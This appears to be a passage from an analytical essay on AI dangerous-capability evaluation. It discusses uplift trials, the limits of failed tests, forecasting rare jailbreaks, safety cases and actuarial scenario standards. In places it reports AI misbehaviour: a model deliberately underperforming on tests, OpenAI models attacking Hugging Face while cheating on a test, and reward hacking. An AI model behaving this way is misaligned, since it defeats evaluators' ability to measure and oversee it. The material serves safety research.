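It is also weak evidence about attackers outside the profile. Participants worked alone and could not study between sessions, so they had at most 156 hours. A real attacker might work for a year with a partner. Trained biologists could recognise errors that misled these students. The models are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate, or as a guide to what people could do with better software around the models. On the other hand, the trial supplied a laboratory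 and simplified parts of the work, so even participants who completed every task had not shown that they could do the whole job unaided.

### What a false alarm costs

Supporters of realistic testing can accept the worst-case rule but dispute the numbers used in it. The rule calls for precautions when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they would prevent, which earlier gave a cut-off of 1%. If four-fifths of that loss would happen even without the model, precautions can prevent only the remaining fifth, and the cut-off rises to 5%. If the precautions also cost twice as much as the developer assumed, it rises to 10%.

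Safeguards can hinder people doing useful work. NIST notes that removing virus and toxin data from a model's training may hinder legitimate researchers. In cybersecurity, a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's developer or an attacker. Model developers therefore can't block all such misuse without refusing some legitimate users.

Restrictions can also weaken defenders. CSIS, arguing against overly restricting cyber-capable AI, cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. It also reports that after July's breach Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. These cases show what defenders could lose, but not how much harm an actual false alarm causes. A developer can reduce that harm by giving defenders access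 first, as NIST suggests for models with strong cyber abilities.

Gekker and colleagues also warn that an overly strict evaluation may make people trust evaluations less, which would matter most when a real danger appears. This is plausible, but they don't present it as a finding.

Realistic tests are also expensive, and few developers could run an eight-week laboratory trial for every model. NIST suggests starting with cheap tests that are easier than the harmful task. If a model fails them, evaluators can reasonably stop, and if it passes, they should move on to something more realistic. In biology, however, leading models often match experts on the easy tests, so evaluators can clear few of them at this stage.

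Evaluators can measure uplift and still treat missed dangers as worse than false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues, who take this view, argue for uplift trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a fivefold improvement. Hong and colleagues' intervals lie well below five, so by that standard their result is reassuring for novices using mid-2025 models. A smaller improvement could still matter if the baseline were high or many people tried.

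### When the profile is too weak

An evaluator who chooses a clumsy attacker will tend to get a reassuring result. Choosing a realistic one is hard even in good faith. Before the Hong trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both predictions were much too high. Yet far more novices than expected managed to grow cells without AI, a task the researchers thought would require a mentor. If experts can misjudge novices in either direction, an attacker profile based on their opinion needs checking against real people.

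Novices may also leave much of a model's ability unused. Zhang reports that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. A trial with novices would then measure their skill at asking questions as much as the model's ability, and better software could close the gap without any change to the model. This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift study to test the model alone, people alone, and people using the model.

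Averages can also mislead, because an attack may need only one success. NIST advises evaluators to look closely at the best performers, who may pose a serious risk even when the average gain is small. The market for attack tools also makes attacker profiles less distinct, since a beginner can download a jailbreak or scaffold that an expert wrote.

Skilled users may gain from AI well before novices do. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project required experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it gives little reason to fear a lone beginner. But it suggests that a trained team could benefit from AI in ways that a trial with students would not reveal.

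Some dangers don't fit a profile of human attackers. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models carried out much of the attack themselves while trying to cheat on a test. An evaluator who considered only which criminals might use the models, and how skilled they were, would have left that case out.

A sensible response is to test what a range of attackers could do with the model, including one a step stronger than the evaluator thinks likely. This is closer to worst-case testing, but the evaluator still has to explain why each attacker is plausible and what that attacker could do without the model.

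A larger laboratory trial with current models would help show how strong the attacker profile needs to be. It should include trained biologists as well as novices, and give some teams more than eight weeks. It would need roughly 350 novices in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, by the usual formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If trained users gained far more than novices, novice trials would be a poor basis for release decisions. In cybersecurity, where attacks are common, developers could compare the profiles they wrote before release with the misuse they later detect. If attackers repeatedly had better tools or larger budgets than the profiles allowed, that would count against this view. If such attackers were rare even with powerful models widely available, the case for testing against much stronger attackers would weaken.

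## The case that failed tests cannot show a model is safe

People who favour worst-case testing and people who favour testing with realistic attackers disagree about how demanding a test should be, but both treat a low score on a good enough test as a reason to release a model. Critics reject that inference. They argue that breaking into a test network proves a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model did not break in with the prompts, tools and number of attempts it was given.

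On one cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The first score had understated the model's ability by a factor of 20. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) uses this case to argue that evaluations establish lower bounds on ability but never upper bounds.

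### The assumptions behind a failed test

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines how developers reason from failed tests to safety. If evaluators can't get a model to do their proxy tasks, developers infer that it probably can't cause the harm either.

Failing a dangerous-capability test shows that a model is safe only if evaluators have thought of every route to harm that an attacker could find. The attack must also depend on the skill they tested. A model that can't write malicious code might still help an attacker who buys the code and needs advice on where to use it. Evaluators must also have drawn out at least as much of the model's ability as an attacker will.

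Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because evaluators then only have to outdo human attackers. A developer can give its evaluators an advantage by letting them fine-tune the model and use a version that doesn't refuse requests, while the public gets only monitored access. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so the justification also depends on the developer's computer security. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state's specialists, and much of what states can do is secret.

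If a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to compare it with. It might find a route to harm that people have overlooked, cause harm without the skill being tested, or deliberately underperform on the test. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions in this case.

A developer that tests at intervals also makes assumptions about the models it will build in between. It looks for precursors, simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions behind this practice. Evaluators must foresee the routes to harm that the next models could use, choose good proxy tasks for the precursors, and get models to show the precursors in tests. The dangerous ability must require the precursors, and they must appear early enough for someone to notice. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable,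 including data, algorithms and computing power, and use that information to make accurate forecasts.

Google's alert threshold, like any warning level set below a danger level, relies on a precursor ability appearing before the dangerous one. If one improvement produces both, they may appear together and leave no time to respond.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them, except where publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would have to stop development if the justifications were inadequate. Publishing would take little effort and would make disagreements easier to locate. The requirement to stop is much more demanding. Since Barnett and Thiergart believe nobody can yet justify the assumptions about autonomous models, their rule would seem to halt work on any model that might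 be dangerous on its own. They also concede that they cannot offer an adequate replacement for evaluations. In the meantime, they recommend conservative limits, outside audits and better security.

### Ten failures and a hundred attempts

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. An evaluator who runs the test ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no successes, but an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

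Ten failures are also compatible with a much higher success rate. The 95% upper limit is the success rate at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 26%. For longer tests with no successes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Bringing the limit below 2% would take 149 failures in a row. The evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row to be equally confident that an attacker with 100 attempts had no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

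These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attempts often aren't. If the 2% is an average over tasks that the model either always or never solves, as in the earlier example of the 40 cyber tasks, an attacker with one randomly chosen task would still have a 2% chance after 100 tries. But an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed sooner than the formula predicts. The attacker also has to recognise a success. A working exploit is usually obvious at once, but it may take weeks in a laboratory to find out which of 100 protocols works.

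The evaluator's own runs may also share a fault. If a broken tool causes all ten failures, the other nine runs add almost no evidence to the first. The 26% limit then applies only to the model with the broken tool, and an attacker whose tools work could succeed far more often.

### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to test

The same arithmetic is a problem for developers whose models answer billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries, but a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it.

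In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests in which none had occurred. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. A jailbreak that fails on nearly every try may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, they can calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each word.

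The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, log S is often close to a straight line, aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The researchers fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

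In an invented test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −9.2 and −6.9, so making the query ten times rarer moves the logarithm a quarter of the way to zero. If the line holds, each further tenfold step moves it a quarter of the remaining way. The strongest query in 10,000 would then work about 0.6% of the time, and the strongest in 100,000 about 2%.

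An attacker can also send many different queries once each. If pᵢ is the chance that query i works, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single query worked often.

They tested the forecasts on four of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

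The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were for a model producing one exact harmful sentence, so they could be extremely small. In a smaller experiment, the team counted any answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku that contained a key term for the substance, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

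Even so, the forecasts spanned at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require spanning six. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. Their simulated attackers didn't change tactics after a failure, whereas real attackers would.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labeled "toxic" in a public dataset. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

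The forecast can fail badly when a small test contains no example of a rare, dangerous kind of input. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary inputs and may contain no information about the rare ones, so a better line-fitting method wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the line fits. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But when they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any training signal that would raise a risk score.

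Other researchers make rare failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model. This method can estimate a harmful-output probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, although 500 ordinary samples would contain only 0.05 such outputs on average.

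*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 100. Adding stages allows estimates for rarer events, and as few as 200 queries can be enough. But the researchers generate the prompts artificially and caution that the results don't show how often users would encounter the behaviour.

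These methods can greatly reduce the number of queries a test needs. But someone still has to decide which behaviour to score, so the methods don't protect against a route to harm that nobody has considered.

### When models stop failing

Arguing that a model is safe because it fails tests depends on having relevant tasks that it still fails, and by early 2026 these were becoming scarce. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the tasks that METR, a non-profit, uses to measure time horizons. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, but the upper end of its 95% interval was about 60 hours because there were so few tasks the model couldn't complete.

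Harder tasks are expensive to prepare. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and pays two people to do each one for comparison. That is 3,200 hours, which at $300 an hour costs $960,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. By the time the tasks are ready, a new model may already be able to solve them.

Anthropic's tests for automated AI research had also become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. To judge whether the model had reached the next danger level, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether it could fully do the job of an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it could not. Those researchers knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

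### Safety cases

A developer can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method came into formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep each case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system.

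The simplest safety case for AI is an inability argument, which is an argument that a model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one without claiming that it would be sufficient or sound. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a more detailed one for cyberattacks.

Their template divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which evaluators can test for, and novel ones, which the developer monitors for after release. For conventional attacks, evaluators start with the least sophisticated ways to cause harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. One example is a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Evaluators choose capture-the-flag challenges that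 require similar skills, and measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. If the model can't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level in any of the test set-ups, evaluators treat this as evidence that it doesn't pose that risk.

Each step of the template includes side-claims, for example that the challenges resemble the real attack and that evaluators used strong enough prompts and tools. It also lists "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review of the choice. Another is that a state may have a private collection of software flaws it could use to fine-tune the model, so they suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for this.

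A safety case of this kind would state its assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart ask, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. A developer that is 90% sure of each of three independent assumptions should be only 73% sure that all three hold. The template treats every claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work could attach probabilities to the claims.

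Once a model is clearly capable of serious harm, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model will behave well. OpenAI relied on safeguards when it released Astra, but much of the evidence for safeguards also comes from failed attempts to break them. Even at Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, there is about a 59% chance that at least one of ten independent jailbreak requests would get through, so the case for release depends heavily on the monitoring that backs up the refusals.

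Trials with human participants give more direct evidence about misuse, but they can take months, and a newer model may be out by then. Outside experts with access to confidential information can also check the developer's reasoning, as METR has done for Anthropic.

### Deciding without proof

A developer still has to decide whether to release, restrict or withhold a model, and every option has drawbacks. Failed tests can inform that decision because they are evidence that the model is safe, even though they can't prove it.

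Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. They expect a dangerous model to fail any one test half the time and a safe model to fail every time. After one failed test, the probability that the model is dangerous drops to 11%. After five independent failed tests, it is about 0.8%, just below the 1% cut-off for precautions in the earlier worst-case example.

The result changes if the tests share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a poor scaffold would make a dangerous model fail all of them. After five failed tests, the probability that the model is dangerous is then 3.1%, and more tests with the same scaffold can never bring it below 2.4%. Tests by a second team with different tools could reduce it further.

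Barnett and Thiergart don't want evaluators to stop testing. They are right that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. But their objection is weaker when several well-equipped teams have tried different methods for a long time and still not found the ability, at least when the concern is misuse by people with fewer resources than those teams.

Developers can also check their predictions against what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replayed the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the estimated rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5,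 the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. One form of reward hacking, in which a model games its training objective, was 21 times as common as predicted. The method is also too coarse to detect very rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues set their detection limit for new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, or 30,000 cases in a billion messages.

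To find out how much confidence a failed test justifies, developers could publish the tasks each model failed, along with the settings and the effort spent. Outside teams could then retry those tasks with better tools over the next year or two. If they rarely succeeded, a failure under similar settings would justify more confidence. If gains like Project Naptime's kept appearing, even a careful failed test should count for little. Developers also need to publish forecasts of rare behaviour before release, then check them at full deployment scale. Such records would be less conclusive for models that act on their own, because the outside teams might overlook the same routes to harm as the original evaluators.

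## What actuaries and financial supervisors count as a reasonable scenario

Insurers had to decide how much to infer from a record without large losses long before AI developers faced the same problem. If a hurricane loss of a given size happens once in 200 years on average, a 30-year record has about an 86% chance of containing none. An insurer that relies only on such a record will leave that loss out. Actuaries, who estimate the future costs of insurance and pensions, therefore follow written standards on which assumptions and scenarios are reasonable. What counts as reasonable depends on the estimate's purpose. An estimate used to set a price should be close to the average outcome, while one used to set an insurer's capital, the money it holds against bad years, has to allow for something much worse.

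### Assumptions without significant bias

The Actuarial Standards Board writes the professional standards for actuaries in the United States. Its standard No. 27 covers the assumptions behind pension estimates, such as how much a plan's investments will earn. Small changes in these assumptions have large effects. A plan that must pay out $100 million in 20 years needs $37.7 million today if its investments earn 5% a year, but only $31.2 million if they earn 6%. An employer that wants to pay in less has a reason to prefer the 6% assumption.

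Under the Actuarial Standards Board's ASOP No. 27, actuaries used to judge an assumption against a "best-estimate range", which left them room to pick the convenient end. The Board moved away from that test in 2013, according to the history in *ASOP No. 27* (2024). Under the revised standard, *ASOP No. 27* (2013), a reasonable assumption must have "no significant bias", among other criteria. The draft had said "unbiased", but the Board softened the word after comments, which was sensible because nobody can prove that a 20-year forecast has no bias at all.

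ASPPA, an American association of pension professionals, explains the same test in a related standard, No. 35, as "not significantly optimistic or pessimistic". As exceptions, an actuary may add a provision for adverse deviation, a deliberate allowance for things going worse than expected, or use different assumptions to assess risk. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Selection of Assumptions for Measuring Pension Obligations*, a later revision of No. 27, clarifies these exceptions and also addresses the combined bias of all the assumptions.

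The combined effect matters in AI evaluation too. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an evaluator underestimates the chance of success at each one by 10%. Each estimate looks reasonable on its own, but the estimate for the whole attack is 41% too low (1 − 0.9⁵).

The exceptions also suggest how to reconcile two of the views on AI testing. A test of a realistic attacker resembles an assumption without significant bias, and a test of the worst credible case resembles an allowance for adverse deviation. Actuaries use both, for different purposes. If an evaluator assumes a very skilled attacker but a very small token budget, the test mixes the two, and readers can't tell whether the result is optimistic or pessimistic.

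### Moderately adverse conditions

Life insurers promise payments that may come due decades later. In an asset adequacy analysis, an actuary checks whether the investments backing those promises would cover the payments. *The Actuary*, a magazine of the Society of Actuaries, notes that regulators want reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, to be able to pay even under "moderately adverse conditions". Such conditions are worse than a central forecast but less severe than a catastrophe, though the phrase doesn't specify their severity with a number.

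The Actuary's *A Hypothetical Actuarial Risk Case Study* (2024) shows how an insurer can appear to meet such a requirement without testing much. Its invented company holds many complex assets, including private equity, but has little experience with them, so it subtracts one flat margin to represent a moderately adverse condition instead of modeling several scenarios. It also assumes low default rates and returns above 7% on its share-like investments. The article concludes that the company has failed to show it could pay future claims if the complex assets did badly.

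Suppose the company has assets of $110 million and promises worth $100 million. Taking a flat margin of 5% off the assets leaves $104.5 million, so the company passes. In a more specific scenario, defaults cost 6% of the assets, and the company then has to sell in a falling market and loses another 6% of what remains, which leaves $97.2 million, so it fails. The flat margin nearly covered either loss alone, but it was set without considering whether both could happen together.

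An AI developer that adds a five-point margin for "better elicitation" has the same problem. The margin may cover a better scaffold or a larger token budget, but not an attacker who has both. The lack of experience made scenarios hard for the company to model, but it was also a reason to try several.

### How severe is severe?

A scenario needs a stated severity as well as a description. Actuaries often represent losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Most losses are then moderate, and a few are very large. Suppose an insurer's annual loss has a median of $10 million and a log standard deviation of 1. A loss z standard deviations above the median on the log scale is then $10 million × eᶻ.

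The mean loss is 10 × e^0.5, or $16.5 million, because a few large losses pull it above the median. Losses will exceed $36 million in one year in ten (z = 1.28) and $131 million in one year in 200 (z = 2.58). Any of these figures could be reasonable for some purpose. A price needs to cover at least the mean, but an insurer that held only $16.5 million would run short in about 31% of years.

European insurance rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a one-in-200-year loss, which is $131 million here. Canadian actuaries have to test scenarios that are severe but plausible. Without a stated probability, that phrase could describe either the $36 million loss or the $131 million one.

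Although the rule specifies a one-in-200 loss, an insurer with few recorded losses can't estimate the size of that loss precisely. Suppose the insurer has recorded only ten losses, and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 1. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8. Even if the median loss is exactly $10 million, the one-in-200 loss could then be anywhere from about $59 million to $1.1 billion.

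A scenario's severity also depends on the period it covers. A one-in-200-year loss has about a 5% chance of happening at least once in ten years, and a one-in-ten-year loss has about a 65% chance. *Climate Scenario Considerations for U.S. Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (Merz, Widman and colleagues, 2025) advises US actuaries who build climate scenarios for insurers' own solvency assessments to consider the time horizon and whether a scenario should be "moderately adverse or extreme". The horizon may be one to five years or 15 to 50. Most of the published scenarios the paper describes come without probabilities, so an insurer can call a scenario extreme without saying how unlikely it thinks the scenario is.

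Merz and colleagues sort their scenarios by two kinds of risk, physical damage from the climate and the cost of moving to a low-carbon economy. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations, and the worst case is the one where both are high. AI evaluators could use a similar grid, with a model's test settings on one axis and its future growth on the other. A generous test budget with slow growth would be a separate case from a small budget with fast growth. A developer that left out a generous budget with fast growth would have to explain why.

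Supervisors also use reverse stress tests, which start from failure and work back to what would cause it. In the earlier invented AI example, an evaluator would look for what could raise the score from 45% to the danger level of 50%. A second attempt was enough, so the evaluator would then ask whether an attacker could plausibly make one. The method is useful when nobody can put a probability on the danger, because it identifies the assumption the decision depends on. It can still miss a cause that nobody involved thinks of.

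### Losses that were not in the record

US insurers learned the limits of historical data from a series of disasters between the late 1980s and mid-1990s. Before Hurricanes Hugo in 1989 and Andrew in 1992, they usually calculated the ratio of catastrophe losses to ordinary losses over the previous 20 to 30 years, then applied it to the ordinary losses they expected. According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026), the hurricanes, earthquakes, wildfire and flood of this period caused losses beyond what the industry had thought possible, and several insurers and reinsurers became insolvent.

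Part of the problem was that people had moved, insured property had become more concentrated, and builders had not followed building codes consistently. Even a perfect record of past storms would therefore have understated what the same storms would cost by then.

The capital rules of the time made the omission worse. Regulators and rating agencies based the capital an insurer needed on the premiums it collected, with no explicit allowance for catastrophes. An insurer that charged too little for hurricane cover could therefore look better capitalised than a similar one that charged enough. AI developers face a comparable incentive if a low score reduces the safeguards they must provide, because leaving out an adverse case then makes the model look safer and lowers the cost of releasing it.

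Companies became liable for asbestos long before anyone made a claim, and the losses took years or decades to emerge. When insurers recognised the size of these liabilities in the mid-1980s, some became insolvent, and others began to exclude such risks or limit their cover. A list of sudden disasters would have left out asbestos because the losses did not come from a single event.

Despite these cases, actuaries have reason to use historical data. The Board notes that some catastrophe models produce unreliable results or don't suit the task, and actuaries use real losses to check them. A scenario that nobody can check against evidence could just as easily be too severe as too mild.

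### The draft standard for catastrophes

The Board adopted standard No. 39, on catastrophe losses, in 2000, and began revising it in 2021. The March 2026 draft defines a catastrophe as a rare event with severe or widespread potential effects, and its examples include cyberattacks and pandemics as well as hurricanes. According to an appendix, recent advances in AI may create new sources of catastrophic liability.

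Under the draft, actuaries should take "reasonable steps" to identify the events that may produce catastrophe losses. The draft doesn't specify how many steps are enough, but an actuary's report must disclose the events the actuary identified, so a reader can look for missing ones.

Actuaries must then assess how far old data apply to the future period. They should consider adjusting the data for changes such as population shifts, inflation and new technology. If the record still doesn't represent the danger well enough, they should consider using a catastrophe model, which simulates possible events or works through a chosen scenario. Under the draft, they should also consider the results of more than one model. An earlier version, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Treatment of Catastrophe or Extreme Event Losses in Future Cost Estimates* (2024), suggested this only for models that were not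 yet mature. One commentator wanted to weaken "should consider" to "may", and the Board refused.

Actuaries should also consider whether events could interact. A second hurricane may do more damage because the first has weakened buildings, and a mudslide may follow a wildfire. An AI evaluator could likewise ask whether an attacker might use one model to find a software flaw and another to write a message that gets a victim to open a file that exploits it.

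Under the one-sentence section on reasonableness, an actuary should be satisfied that the estimates "reasonably reflect the anticipated distribution of catastrophe losses". The 2024 version required "a reasonable frequency and severity distribution", but two commentators objected that frequency and severity can be hard to specify. Several others called the section redundant, but the Board kept it. The new wording is easier to satisfy and leaves the meaning of "reasonably" mostly to the actuary's judgement.

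Documentation requirements partly offset that freedom. Actuaries must keep records that would let another actuary qualified in the same field assess whether their work was reasonable. They must also disclose their data, methods, assumptions and reasons, and say where they have departed materially from the standard. They don't have to disclose confidential information, so an outsider may not see the whole file, but a qualified reviewer with access to it should be able to follow the reasoning.

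Comments on the draft closed on 1 July 2026. Kent (2026), writing that day for a council of the American Academy of Actuaries, asked the Board to add mass torts, which are large groups of related injury claims, to its examples of catastrophes. She also wanted actuaries to be free to use catastrophe models even when historical data are sufficient, but asked for the standard to say they "may consider" the models instead of "should consider" them. She proposed no change to the sentence on reasonableness. The text was still a proposal then and would take effect four months after the Board adopted it.

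### Separating those who imagine from those who price

Standards can require actuaries to look for catastrophes, but can't give them a method for finding ones that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this problem for AI. It points out that regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to know how often the drug causes it, whereas nobody can list all the harms from advanced AI that need a probability.

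Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Their procedure is meant to move events from the last group into the second. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe and sends it to a separate community of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost, and they revise their estimates for events that have happened. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and repeats the process with a new story.

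The model for this is an exercise that US insurers already carry out under the federal terrorism insurance programme. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta. The government specifies the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. These details let insurers estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers, even though nothing like this has happened in any city. The exercise is mainly about the size of the loss. Carpenter and colleagues would add a probability, which is harder to estimate.

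In Carpenter and colleagues' model, the expected annual cost of a risk is its frequency multiplied by the average loss, so an event that happens once in 50 years and costs $5 billion adds $100 million a year. If an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically has a 25% chance of taking this event into account, that analyst will underestimate the annual cost by $75 million on average, and by $750 million across ten such events. Carpenter and colleagues expect speculation to help most in its early rounds, because other analysts may gradually become aware of the same dangers. They recommend continuing as long as another round is worth more than it costs.

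This result depends heavily on how accurate the underwriters' estimates are. The basic model treats those estimates as the benchmark, and when it includes errors in the size of a loss, those errors average zero by assumption. If underwriters priced the $100 million risk at $500 million, they would be further from the truth than someone who ignored it. Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger and work through a case in which anxious underwriters wrongly lead a regulator to prohibit or delay a technology. They therefore go too far in claiming that even biased speculation is better than none.

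Insurers keep the people who write disaster scenarios separate from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A vivid scenario about a $1 trillion disaster might persuade a worried reader that it has a 1% chance of happening each year, which makes the expected annual cost $10 billion. An underwriter might notice that the disaster requires four unlikely steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened. The annual probability is then 0.01%, and the expected annual cost is $100 million.

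The separation does less to prevent omissions, because underwriters can only price the stories they receive. If the storytellers favour dramatic events or dangers they already understand, the final estimate will share that bias. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using varied teams and auditing how they produce their scenarios. In AI, this would mean a developer should not be the only one writing threat scenarios for its own model.

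The proposal is still theoretical, and its mathematics also simplifies the problem. It treats catastrophes as arriving independently at a steady average rate, but one successful cyberattack may lead to many copycat attacks. Publishing every story could help attackers, or help an AI system find ways to act that its overseers had not prepared for, so the agency might need to keep some private. Someone who has priced 100 imagined disasters may also become overconfident and forget the ones that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the idea has any value is to try it.

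### Where the comparison with AI fails

Catastrophe insurers have decades of claims data, even if the worst events are missing from it. Evaluators have no such record for catastrophic misuse of AI. They have test scores, experiments and some smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which are little help in estimating how often a disaster would happen or how much it would cost. An evaluator who assumed the lognormal curve from the earlier example would have no losses from which to estimate its spread.

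The Board's draft says that probability-based models may be inappropriate when the models are at an early stage, when losses depend on changing law, or when new dangers may emerge after an insurer has promised cover. Most of these conditions apply to AI. The draft then suggests working through chosen scenarios without simulating a full range of outcomes. That is practical advice, but it would leave an AI evaluator with a handful of scenarios and no distribution of losses, which the sentence on reasonableness requires.

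AI systems also change much faster than hurricane risks. Insurers can adjust old hurricane losses for new houses and higher prices because they know roughly how both have changed. AI models and scaffolds can improve greatly within months, in ways that are much harder to adjust for. AI evaluations also differ from hurricane models because people who want to cause harm will look for the case that evaluators left out.

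The actuarial standards can rely on judgement at almost every step partly because another qualified actuary can review the work. AI evaluation has no licensed profession. Evaluators come from machine learning, security, biology and other fields, and they share no qualification or code of practice. Adopting the word "reasonable" without a similar system of review would give developers an actuary's freedom to use judgement without the same accountability.

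An insurer that leaves a catastrophe out of its scenarios may itself go bankrupt if that catastrophe happens. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had no contract with the developer, so the developer has less reason to look for scenarios it has left out.

### Testing whether the norms can transfer

Developers can adopt some of these norms now, even without a record of past losses. They can give a central estimate and an adverse one separately, list the scenarios they considered, and say which ones they left out. They can also state how likely they think the adverse case is, or say that they don't know.

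To test whether the probabilities are reliable, several teams could receive the same model and evidence, then independently write scenarios and estimate their probabilities. If their estimates for similar events usually agreed within a factor of three, that would be a good sign, although the teams could all be wrong. If the estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, a phrase such as "one in 200 years" would mean little for AI.

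Underwriters could also price smaller events whose outcomes will be known within a year, such as specified kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. If they gave each of 100 events a 5% chance, about five should occur. If fifteen occurred, that would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low, provided the events were largely independent. Poor estimates would be a reason not to have the same underwriters price a catastrophe, though accurate ones wouldn't prove that they could.

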